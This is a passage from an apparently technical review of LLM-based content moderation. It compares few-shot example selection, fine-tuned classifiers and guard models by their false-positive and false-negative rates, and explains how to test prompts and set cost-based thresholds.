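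That is a large gain, but the test was unusually easy for retrieval. HateCheck fills templates with the names of different groups, and Bateni drew the examples from the test set itself, leaving out only the sentence being judged. The examples for "I hate women" therefore include "I despise women", and the model mostly has to match the sentence to a near-copy. Bateni points out that the result may not carry over to other data. It may carry over to spam campaigns and copied threats, where near-copies of old posts keep arriving.

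A static set can also include borderline harmless examples. An insult and a question about pruning roses show the forum's model what an insult is, but not whether to allow "I was an idiot". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) makes this argument about training data for a guard model. It pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject and in similar words, because a generic safe prompt doesn't show why a sensitive subject can be allowed. It is reasonable to expect the same of examples in a prompt, and OpenAI's guide gives similar advice, but the paper's argument is about fine-tuning.

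Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, seem at first to provide the missing evidence. They gave six models ten harmful and ten harmless examples from each of five datasets of toxic language. They chose the examples either at random or by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and "ambiguous" examples generally worked best. On a dataset about sexism, these raised Llama3-70B's F1 from 0.672 without examples to as much as 0.752.

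But "ambiguous" here means close to the dataset's median level of disagreement, measured by entropy (0.69 for an even split). In four of the five datasets, the median was below 0.08, so annotators probably largely agreed on most of the "ambiguous" examples there. The most disputed examples were in a separate "difficult" group, which worked best on tweets about Brexit, while random examples worked best on posts from the social network Gab. The study therefore gives little support for filling a prompt with borderline cases.

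### Retrieved or random examples

Bonagiri and colleagues found that examples chosen for coverage raised accuracy on YouTube titles by 5 to 10 percentage points over prompts with no examples. Of the three ways they measured how well examples matched a title, BERTScore worked best. It raised GPT-4o-Mini from about 69% to 78.6% with 12 examples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 70% to 78.3% with 14. The number of examples hardly mattered, since GPT-4o-Mini did as well with eight as with 14. Because the baseline prompts had no examples, the gains reflect both having examples at all and choosing them well.

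The GermEval study separates the two. Gnadt and colleagues tested six ways of choosing eight balanced examples for each tweet and averaged F1 over four kinds of prompt, from a bare list of legal sections to a separate question for each legal step:

| Selection | Gemma-4 26B | Gemma-4 E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | EuroLLM 22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.696 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.388 |
| Diverse | 0.701 | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.384 |
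| Nearest by BM25 | 0.693 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.430 |
| Nearest by embedding | 0.709 | 0.607 | 0.579 | 0.438 |
| BM25 and embedding combined | 0.705 | 0.598 | 0.579 | 0.427 |
| Near but varied | 0.709 | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.401 |
| Best minus worst | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.054 |

Only EuroLLM, the weakest model, gained much from similar examples. Qwen did better with random ones. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from having examples at all. Choosing similar examples may have helped little partly because the forced balance hides which label is most common among the most similar tweets. The tweets also resemble each other, so even a random example may be fairly relevant.

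The error rates vary more between methods than F1 does. This table sets the earlier rates for balanced examples in random order, which the software had chosen by embedding similarity, beside those for random examples with the same six-step prompt:

| Model | False-positive rate: random | Nearest by embedding | False-negative rate: random | Nearest by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 17% | 13% | 21% | 26% |
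| Gemma-4 E4B | 36% | 34% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26% | 29% | 23% | 29% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 70% | 57% | 13% | 13% |

With similar examples, Gemma-4 26B flagged fewer harmless tweets but missed more harmful ones, which looks like an overall shift toward flagging less. EuroLLM got better at telling harmful tweets from harmless ones, and Qwen got worse. When Gnadt and colleagues asked Qwen about each legal step separately, similar examples instead reduced its misses from 84% to 57% and raised its wrongful flags from about 5% to 12%. A team couldn't predict from these results how retrieving similar examples would change its own system's errors.

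### The best of 30 static sets

Gnadt and colleagues also searched for a good static set for Gemma-4 26B. They drew 30 random sets of four harmful and four harmless tweets, tried each on the same 300 tweets, and kept the one with the highest F1. With the six-step prompt, this set reached 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the best retrieval method. With the prompt that named only the legal sections, another set chosen the same way reached 0.723, compared with 0.695.

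Some of the tweets used to choose the example sets may also have been used to score them. Gnadt and colleagues kept the 300 tweets used for choosing apart from the pool that supplied the examples, so no candidate set contained a tweet it was tested on. But the 300 came from the same 3,263 labelled tweets as the cross-validated results, and Gnadt and colleagues don't say that they left these tweets out of the final scoring.

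Even if the 300 tweets were included, the overlap probably can't explain the whole lead, because they make up only 9% of the total. If luck had raised the winning set's F1 on them by 0.07, the overall score would rise by only about 0.006, while the lead with the six-step prompt is 0.021. Retrieval also benefited from some luck, because 0.733 is the score of the best of six methods, and the same tweets were used to pick that method and to score it.

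Random examples drawn afresh for each tweet scored 0.717 with the same prompt. Searching among static sets improved on that by 0.037, while using the nearest examples improved on it by 0.016. A bad static set would presumably lose a similar amount, and it would affect every post. The winning set's harmless examples include abuse of an unnamed group and a fantasy about driving into people on a motorway. These examples may have helped the model learn that vile tweets aren't always defamatory, though nobody has tested that explanation.

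The evidence for static sets is still limited. It comes from one model and one dataset, and Gnadt and colleagues did not enter a static set in the competition. They report only F1 for static sets, so we don't know which errors these sets reduced. They also expect static sets to degrade more than written instructions when the content changes.

### New kinds of harm

Retrieval has the clearest advantage when content changes, because a team can respond by adding labelled examples to the pool. Class-RAG did badly on a set of image-generation prompts that differed from its training data. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples to its pool, many of them from the same source as the test, raised this to 0.791. The harmless items in that test were captions of ordinary photographs, so the model may partly have learned to recognise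 captions. Chen and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the new data.

Examples also make moderation slower and more expensive. In the study of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues compared random, typical and retrieved examples with a detailed written policy. On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 with the best example-based approach and 0.60 with the policy. Judging the posts with examples took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as with the policy. On models the researchers ran themselves, it took more than six times as long.

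## When does a fine-tuned classifier make fewer or different errors?

A team with a pool of labelled posts can fine-tune a model on them instead of putting them in a prompt. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its verdicts match the labels. The prompt then needs no examples, so the team doesn't have to choose an order for them. Fine-tuned classifiers usually separate harmful posts from harmless ones better when the posts resemble their training data. But the balance of harmful and harmless posts in that data can also push them towards wrongful flags or misses.

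### The offset that training leaves behind

For each training post, the usual penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Imagine a model that can't tell posts apart and gives them all the same probability p of being unsafe. If a share π of the training posts is harmful, the average penalty is:

−π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals π, so a model that learned nothing else about the posts would still learn their class balance. A model that can tell posts apart does best by following Bayes' rule with π as the prior, which adds ln(π / (1 − π)) to its log-odds.

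Balanced training data give an offset of 0. If 12.7% of the posts are harmful, as in the GermEval data, the offset is −1.93. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, that offset would lower the false-positive rate from 9.1% to 0.4% and raise the false-negative rate from 9.1% to 48%.

This offset is easier to correct than one from a prompt, because the team can estimate its size from the known class balance of the training data but can't calculate in advance how strongly a model will react to eight examples. The correction is only approximate because real models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly and tend to be overconfident.

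### Fine-tuning on the German tweets

Gnadt and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4 E4B, the smaller of their two Gemma models, on the GermEval tweets. They compressed the original weights, kept them fixed, and trained small added components called adapters. The prompt contained the six legal steps and no examples. Each cross-validation run used about 2,450 tweets for training, about 310 of them harmful.

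The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.741, a precision of 0.702 and a recall of 0.431. The table compares it with prompted models, using error rates calculated from precision and recall, and d′, the measure of separation from the earlier GermEval discussion:

| Model | F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E4B, same prompt, not fine-tuned | 0.420 | 62% | 11% | 0.94 |
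| Gemma-4 E4B, best prompt with examples | 0.659 | 18% | 38% | 1.25 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned | 0.741 | 3% | 57% | 1.76 |
| Gemma-4 26B, best prompt with retrieved examples | 0.733 | 13% | 26% | 1.75 |

Fine-tuning made the small model much better at separating harmful tweets from harmless ones, but also much less likely to flag tweets. The training data probably explain part of this drop in flagging, since only about one tweet in eight was harmful and Gnadt and colleagues don't report rebalancing the data.

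The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged about 76 tweets and missed 236. The prompted 26B model wrongly flagged about 383 and missed 108. Choosing the fine-tuned model therefore avoids about 2.4 wrongful flags for each extra miss, which makes it the better choice for removing posts automatically. The prompted model is better for finding posts that a person will review, and Gnadt and colleagues also consider the fine-tuned model less suitable for that purpose.

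That judgement may apply only to the model's default verdicts. The two models have almost the same d′, so they seem to separate the tweets equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, lowering the fine-tuned model's threshold until it wrongly flags 13% of harmless tweets would cut its misses from 57% to about 26%. Testing this would take the probability of "True" for each tweet.

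On the competition's 577 new tweets, the fine-tuned model scored 0.74 and the prompted 26B model scored 0.72. So few of those tweets were harmful that the gap could be due to chance. Still, the small fine-tuned model, with a short prompt, did about as well as the much larger prompted model, which needed eight retrieved examples for every tweet.

### Balanced training data on Reddit

An older study, *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite pattern, with fine-tuned models catching more violations than prompted ones. The researchers used comments from 15 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers enforce each community's rules. For each community, they took 5,000 comments that moderators had removed and 5,000 that had stayed up. They fine-tuned three small models on a balanced set of 8,000 of each community's comments and tested them on the other 2,000.

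They compared these models with larger ones that received only the rules, the comment and the comment before it. The error rates below follow from the reported accuracy and recall:

| Model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo, fine-tuned | 22% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 23% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version, prompted | 13% | 55% |

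Each fine-tuned model made the two kinds of error about equally often, as expected from training on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. GPT-4o flagged only about 29% of the comments, although half were violations, so the fine-tuned models flagged more than it did. In the GermEval study, the prompted models flagged far too much, and the fine-tuned model flagged less. Whether fine-tuning appears to raise or lower misses therefore depends on the training balance and on the prompted model used for comparison.

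When Zhan and colleagues added two or four random examples to GPT-4o's prompt in five communities, its accuracy rose by less than four points or fell. Newer models may do better on these comments, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest.

Zhan and colleagues also tested sets in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the comments were violations, for the communities where the fine-tuned models had done best and worst. At 1%, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate averaged 0.79 for Mistral-NeMo and 0.70 for GPT-4o. The averages hardly changed at 5% or 10%, as expected, because this measure doesn't depend on prevalence. Mistral-NeMo was therefore better than GPT-4o at separating violations from other comments, but we can't tell from these averages how many flags would be wrong.

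Based on the error rates in the table, if 5% of comments broke the rules, about 16% of Mistral-NeMo's flags and about 15% of GPT-4o's would be correct. GPT-4o would no longer have the higher precision, and neither model would be precise enough to remove comments without human review. Zhan and colleagues' suggestion to use the prompted models for automatic removal is based on the balanced test, where those models had higher precision.

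The fine-tuned models' mistakes also reflect how the moderators behaved. In r/changemyview, a debating community, users award each other a "delta" for a persuasive argument. The models flagged several short comments about deltas that moderators had left up, but moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. Zhan and colleagues thought the models were right and the moderators had overlooked these comments. A less defensible mistake was flagging "Very succinctly stated", a joke about a reply of more than 300 words.

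### Ten models on the same items

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, compares ready-made guard models with general-purpose ones. Its seven datasets cover very different material:

- BeaverTails pairs users' prompts with a chatbot's replies.
- XSTest includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.
- Ethics describes actions that are morally acceptable or not.
- WildGuard contains prompts, some written to trick a model.
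- Aegis contains prompts and conversations labelled by type of harm.
- ToxiChat contains offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen contains statements about social groups.

Hu left Ethics out of the comparison with guard models because they aren't designed to judge whether ordinary actions are moral. On the other six datasets, the average error rates were:

| Model | Type | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
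|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | General-purpose | 20% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General-purpose | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-purpose | 16% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | General-purpose | 40% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General-purpose | 11% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General-purpose | 82% | 9% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% |

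All four guard models had a lower false-positive rate than the 33% average for the general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything, raises that average considerably, and without it the average is 23%. OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B had false-positive rates no higher than those of some guard models.

The guard models differed more in the harmful content they missed. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories. A team that needs the other categories would have to retrain ShieldGemma or add another model. WildGuard and Aegis missed the least, but their training data overlap with the datasets that share their names, so the comparison overstates their performance.

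Llama Guard 3's misses may be due more to a high threshold for flagging content than to an inability to recognize harmful content. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would miss about 17% instead of 35% if its threshold were low enough to match WildGuard's false-positive rate. By the same calculation, ShieldGemma would still miss about 26%.

A model can also shift from mostly flagging harmless content on one dataset to mostly missing harmful content on another. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B missed none of the harmful items in XSTest but 47% of the immoral actions in Ethics. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless ToxiGen sentence about coming out to one's parents. OLMo-2-7B let through a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, perhaps because it contains no slur.

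These general-purpose models date from 2023 to early 2025. Hu also ran the newer gpt-5.4-mini on all seven datasets, where it wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. It made fewer mistakes than most of the older models, but its rate of missing harmful items was still higher than its rate of wrongly flagging harmless ones.

### An offset with no examples at all

Hu's prompts contained no examples, yet a trivial change to them could reverse a model's errors. The models chose between option (A), which flagged the item, and option (B), which didn't. Hu swapped the two letters and tested four general-purpose models again on three datasets. These are some of the results:

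| Model and dataset | False-positive rate, before and after the swap | False-negative rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3%, 73% | 80%, 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5%, 31% | 33%, 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26%, 4% | 6%, 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97%, 33% | 0%, 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12%, 6% | 27%, 33% |

OLMo-2-7B favoured whichever option came second, so it mostly approved actions before the options were swapped and mostly condemned them afterwards. Gemma-2-9B shifted the other way. In four of the twelve model-dataset combinations, the swap turned a model that mainly flagged too much into one that mainly missed harm, or the reverse. Rewording the instructions did this in only one combination, though it cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%.

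Removing the examples from a prompt therefore doesn't remove its offset. Fine-tuning with one fixed answer format should help, because training can correct a preference for one of the answers. Hu did not run the swap on the guard models, so the benchmark doesn't show whether it does.

### Content unlike the training data

A fine-tuned classifier can lose the advantage of its training when the content changes. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) compared prompted models with fine-tuned encoders in eight languages other than English. An encoder is usually a small model that reads a whole text at once and outputs a category instead of writing an answer. The prompted models included versions of LLaMA, Aya, Qwen and BloomZ, tested with and without examples in the prompt.

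The fine-tuned encoders did better on most of the datasets of real posts, but the prompted models generalised better to functional tests such as HateCheck, which are sets of short, artificial sentences. One likely reason is that a fine-tuned encoder can learn patterns specific to one dataset, such as which words usually appear in its hateful posts, and these don't help with artificial sentences. The best prompt also differed between languages, so a team may need a separate prompt for each language it moderates.

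Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drop when they used models fine-tuned for one Reddit community in another. Accuracy averaged 58% in r/askscience, 64% in r/IAmA and 69% in r/movies, compared with 50% for guessing. In each community, the best model fine-tuned for a different community did at least as well as the best prompted model. But they picked that model by its results on the test comments, which a new community without labels couldn't do.

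### When only 1% of harmless posts may be flagged

Many newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This usually makes them more accurate, but it can make them worse when a platform can tolerate very few wrongful flags. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a safety dataset that includes written reasoning. They tested it on nine sets of prompts and chatbot replies, with and without the reasoning step.

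With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, the model caught 77% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones. Chegini and colleagues then raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of harmless items, and it caught only 13.8% of harmful ones. Under the same limit, it caught 40.0% when it answered directly. On the platform with 100,000 posts, of which 1% are harmful, both versions would wrongly flag about 990 posts. The version with reasoning would catch 138 harmful posts, compared with 400 for the version without it.

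The explanation is the model's confidence in its wrong verdicts. Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless posts, and at most 1%, or ten, may be wrongly flagged. If reasoning leads the model to give 20 of these posts a score of 0.999, the threshold has to be above 0.999, and every harmful post that scores below the threshold is missed. If the model gave the same 20 posts a score of 0.7, the threshold could be much lower.

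Chegini and colleagues tracked how this confidence develops by interrupting the reasoning after each token and recording the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. On average across many wrongly flagged messages, it rose steadily as the reasoning went on.

In this case, fine-tuning widened the gap between answering directly and reasoning first. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B caught about 32% of harmful items when it answered directly and about 30% when it reasoned first, at the same 1% limit. Fine-tuning raised the first figure by about eight points and lowered the second by about 16. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the researchers did not fine-tune, also did worse with reasoning, catching 17% instead of 31%.

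Two remedies helped. One was to instruct the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain, which raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, again at a limit of 1%. The other was to average the model's scores with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues tested averaging on a different task, checking whether answers were faithful to a source. On questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B caught 27% of unfaithful answers without reasoning, 71% with it and 79% with the average. Reasoning helped there because it led to few confident mistakes. Averaging costs more because the model has to run both ways.

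### Guard models that read a policy

Earlier guard models learned fixed categories of harm in training. Many recent ones are fine-tuned to apply whatever policy the prompt contains, so they combine fine-tuning with prompting. *CoPE* (2025) describes a version of Gemma 2 9B that takes any written policy and a post, and answers with a 0 or a 1. IBM's Granite Guardian now accepts a user's own definitions of risk without further training, according to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026).

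*AdaGuard* (2026) uses policies of numbered rules to judge the behaviour of AI agents. The same number can stand for different rules in different policies, so the model can't memorise what each number means. The four-billion-parameter version gave the right overall verdict for 89.3% of cases on one benchmark and 71.8% on another.

Training a model to reason about policies seems to improve its F1 score moderately. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model scores 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 79.9% on ToxicChat, compared with 78.7% and 75.9% for the general-purpose model it was built from. F1 doesn't show whether the gain came from fewer wrongful flags or fewer misses.

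It is also hard to measure how well such a model follows a policy. *CoPE* points out that the same post can violate one policy and be acceptable under another, and that most public datasets don't include the instructions their annotators followed. An apparent error may just mean that the model and the annotators had different rules.

No published test seems to have varied the balance or order of examples in the prompt of a policy-reading guard model, even though OpenAI's guide recommends including examples. Results from Meta's Class-RAG suggest that they would have some effect. That classifier, which was fine-tuned to use retrieved examples, followed false labels for nearly all harmless items. But a model trained mainly on written policies might rely less on examples.

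*Safety Reconstructed* provides indirect evidence that nearby text affects guard models. Several guard models that generate text word by word became much less accurate when harmless filler followed the harmful part of a text. They did better when the harmful part was near the end, which resembles recency bias. In another test, WildGuard and several other guard models changed about 30% of their verdicts on chatbot replies because of the user's prompt, which they were not supposed to judge. Labelled examples might likewise affect the verdict on a post, but the two situations differ.

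### Labels, policy changes and speed

Fine-tuning needs far more labels than a prompt does. The GermEval model learned from about 310 harmful tweets, and each Reddit model from 4,000 removed comments. If 1% of posts are harmful, a team labelling random posts would have to read about 31,000 to find 310 harmful ones, or 400,000 to find 4,000. A platform that already employs moderators can use their past decisions, as Zhan and colleagues did, but the model will also copy the moderators' inconsistencies.

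Those labels become less useful when the rules change, because the classifier then needs new labels and retraining. OpenAI recommends its policy-reading model for new harms and for subjects too subtle for a small classifier. Gnadt and colleagues also expect performance to drop more for fine-tuned models than for models given written instructions when the content itself changes.

A team that runs its own model decides when the model changes. Zhan and colleagues gave the same prompts to two versions of GPT-4o, released in May and August 2024. The false-positive rate fell from about 20% to 13%, while the false-negative rate rose from 44% to 55%. The difference was almost entirely in how readily the model flagged comments, since d′, which measures how well it separates the two classes, hardly changed (0.97 and 0.99). The newer version let through 2,166 comments that the older one had correctly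 flagged, and a team using the model through OpenAI's interface might have noticed only a drop in flags.

Small classifiers are also much faster. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters whose input includes the names and descriptions of its categories. On the same graphics processor, it took 26 milliseconds to classify a short text, while Qwen3Guard, with eight billion parameters, took 426. ShieldGemma has 27 billion parameters but took only 85 milliseconds, because it writes a single word while Qwen3Guard writes a structured answer. The length of the answer can therefore affect speed more than the size of the model.

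GLiGuard's average F1 on harmful prompts was 87.7%, compared with 89.4% for the best of six larger guard models. Its categories are less flexible than a written policy, because users can combine only tasks it was trained for.

GLiGuard's errors also depend on how it combines two checks. It flags a prompt if either its general safety check or its check for 14 harm categories finds a problem, so the second check can only add flags. Adding the category check raised F1 from 95.8% to 99.0% on HarmBench, a set of attack prompts, but lowered it from 73.0% to 69.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute such losses to extra false positives, and list GLiGuard's sensitivity to harmless trigger words as a problem still to fix.

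## How should a moderation team test its examples and set its threshold?

A team that uses a few-shot prompt can change its errors by changing the examples or moving the threshold. The same examples affect different models so differently that the team has to measure their effects on its own posts. AI companies publish some advice on writing the first version of the prompt but say little about the ratio or order of the examples.

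### What the companies advise

OpenAI wrote its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools. When a prompt covers several policies, the guide suggests including one or two examples each of violations and non-violations for every policy. It also recommends running a new policy through the model before launch to find unclear examples.

Anthropic's *Content moderation* tells developers to collect posts that should be flagged, posts that should be allowed and difficult cases before building anything. But it uses these posts to define categories and test the system, and its sample prompts contain no labelled posts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the general advice to vary examples enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. A run of four harmful examples at the end of a prompt could be such a pattern. Anthropic's *best practices for prompt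 engineering* adds that Claude 4.x models pay very close attention to details in examples.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead uses only examples of what to block. In its *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a customer defines a forbidden topic and can add up to five sample phrases. The instructions also advise against defining exceptions. The harmful share of the examples is therefore always 100%, so a customer can test only whether adding phrases helps.

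None of this advice covers how the ratio or order of the examples changes the two error rates.

### A test that isolates the examples

To measure the effect of balance, a team should keep the policy text, the number of examples and the pool of labelled posts the same. With eight examples, it could test sets with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 harmful ones. For each of the three mixed sets, it could test three orders, with the harmful examples first, last, or alternating with the others as evenly as possible. The other two sets contain only one label, so each has only one label pattern, which makes 3 × 3 + 2 = 11 combinations in total.

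One unusual example could distort the result, so each combination needs several draws from the pool. For each draw, the team can pick eight harmful and eight harmless posts and number them. The set with two harmful examples uses harmful posts 1 and 2 and harmless posts 1 to 6. The next set replaces two of the harmless posts with harmful posts 3 and 4, and so on, so that neighbouring sets differ in only two examples. Five draws give 55 prompts.

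The pool should contain no near-copies of the test posts. *Represented but misread*, which asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text, drew its examples from different sources than the text being judged. It also used four sets of examples per condition and alternated the label of the last example between sets.

The five draws also show how much the result depends on the particular examples. Suppose going from two harmful examples to six raises the false-positive rate by 0.8, 1.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points in the five draws. The mean is 0.9, and a 95% confidence interval based on these five differences runs from about 0.4 to 1.4 points. An interval based only on the number of test posts would leave out the variation between draws and could be too narrow.

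Eleven combinations form 55 pairs. If the examples made no difference, nearly three of these pairs would still look significant at the 5% level on average. The team should therefore choose a few comparisons in advance or correct for the number of comparisons it makes.

### How many labelled posts the test needs

Suppose a team wants to tell a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If it tests each prompt on a separate sample, the number of harmless posts per prompt is:

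n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard bell curve values for the chosen significance and power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 posts. On samples of that size, the first prompt would wrongly flag about 23 posts and the second about 46. The 95% intervals for these error rates would be about 0.7% to 1.5% and 1.5% to 2.7%.

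Smaller tests can still reveal large differences. Hu found that about 100 items per dataset were enough to show whether a model mainly flagged too much or missed too much. But only about 50 of those items were harmless, so a false-positive rate of 2% would mean about one wrongful flag per dataset.

By the same formula, a team needs about 1,100 harmful posts per prompt to tell a false-negative rate of 20% from one of 25%. If 1% of posts are harmful, it would have to label about 110,000 random posts to find that many. It can instead collect harmful posts separately, because each error rate is calculated from only one class. However, if it collects them from posts that its current classifier flagged, the test will leave out the harmful posts that the classifier misses.

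One solution is to label every post that the current classifier rates as even slightly suspicious, plus a random one in fifty of the rest. Each of the randomly chosen posts then counts fifty times in the error rates. The weighting makes the intervals wider, but the sample still represents all posts.

Labeling the posts will probably cost much more than running the model. Running 55 prompts on 3,400 posts takes 187,000 calls. If each prompt is 1,000 tokens long, the input would cost about $19 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $935 with Claude Opus 5, at the prices in Anthropic's moderation guide.

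### Running every prompt on the same posts

A team can use fewer labels by giving every prompt the same posts. Say prompts A and B each judge the same 2,300 harmless posts:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 3 |
| A doesn't flag | 26 | 2,251 |

A's false-positive rate is 1% and B's is 2%. The 20 posts that both prompts flag and the 2,251 that neither flags don't affect the difference, so McNemar's test uses only the 29 posts that just one prompt flags. If the prompts were equally likely to flag a post wrongly, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 26 would be about 0.000015, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

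If the prompts disagree at this rate, a shared sample of about 1,000 harmless posts is enough for the original goal of 5% significance and 80% power. With separate samples, the team would need 4,600 posts in total. If the two prompts' errors were unrelated, the shared sample would need about 2,300 posts, still half as many to label as with separate samples.

The table can also help identify an offset. If B only adds the same amount to every post's log-odds, it will flag every post that A flags and some others, so the "A only" cell should be zero. If each prompt flags many posts that the other doesn't, the examples have also changed the ranking of the posts. Some models give different answers to the same prompt, so the team should run A twice to see how many disagreements arise by chance.

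Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, show why changes in individual decisions matter. They had models decide which studies belonged in a literature review, based on titles and abstracts. In one review, judging 20 studies per prompt instead of one raised Llama-3.3-70B's F2 (like F1, but with more weight on recall) from 0.37 to 0.46. Yet 85 decisions got worse and only 29 improved. The counts imply that the model found 29 more relevant studies, lost 13 that it had found before, and wrongly included 72 more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a relevant study than to include an irrelevant one.

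### Setting the threshold from the costs

If a post has a probability p of being harmful, leaving it up has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful flag). Flagging is cheaper when:

p > cost of a wrongful flag / (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a miss)

If the gardening forum considers a miss 20 times as bad as a wrongful flag, its threshold is 1 / 21, or 4.8%. The forum should flag a post with a 10% chance of being harmful, because the expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2 from leaving it up and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from flagging it.

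This formula needs calibrated probabilities, and raw scores can be very far from those. To calibrate the general-purpose models in his benchmark, Hu had to divide their log-odds by factors of 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 9.0 turns a raw score of 99% into 62%. The 62% applies only to Hu's test set, where half the items were harmful. If 1% of a platform's posts are harmful, and its harmful and harmless posts each resemble those in the test set, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to 1.7%.

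A team can avoid calibration by trying many thresholds on labelled posts and choosing the one with the lowest total cost. Hu gives the average cost per post as:

R = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × false-negative rate

Here π is the prevalence and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a wrongful flag. These are the costs on the platform with 100,000 posts, 1% of them harmful, if the scores follow the earlier bell curves and λ is 20:

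| Threshold on the raw score | Wrongful flags | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,030 | 91 | 10,850 |
| 0.62 | 4,730 | 159 | 7,900 |
| 0.71 | 2,630 | 232 | 7,270 |
| 0.82 | 970 | 369 | 8,360 |
| 0.88 | 380 | 500 | 10,380 |

In this illustration, the best raw threshold is 0.71. A post with that raw score has a 4.8% chance of being harmful, so the formula and the search give equivalent thresholds. Using 0.048 as the threshold on the raw score would flag about 75% of harmless posts.

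A threshold can also be set to help estimate how much harmful content a platform has. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) includes a rule that makes the number of flags equal the number of positive items in the labelled data, so that wrongful flags and misses cancel out in the count. In the illustration, this rule would produce about 470 wrongful flags and 470 misses, at a cost of 9,900.

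The team should choose the threshold on one set of labelled posts and measure the error rates on another. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) does this for medical images, using the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and finds that the implicit threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. Without a separate test set, part of the apparent gain from adjusting the threshold may be luck, as with the tuned GermEval prompt whose advantage disappeared on new tweets.

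### Offsets that change from post to post

A threshold chosen this way corrects for any constant offset in the scores and, unlike contextual calibration, doesn't require an input that should score as neutral. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) uses the same idea to combine several classifiers. It finds a threshold for each classifier on labelled data, shifts that classifier's scores so that the threshold falls at 0.5, and then averages the shifted scores across classifiers.

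Retrieved examples can have a different offset for each post. Suppose they add 1 to the log-odds of half the posts and subtract 1 from the rest, regardless of whether the posts are harmful. In the bell-curve illustration, the first half would then have a false-positive rate of 25.2% and a false-negative rate of 2.3%, and the other half would have the reverse. Overall, both rates would rise from 9.1% to 13.8%.

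The average offset is zero, so a single threshold has nothing to correct. Raising it would improve decisions on the first half of the posts and worsen them on the second.

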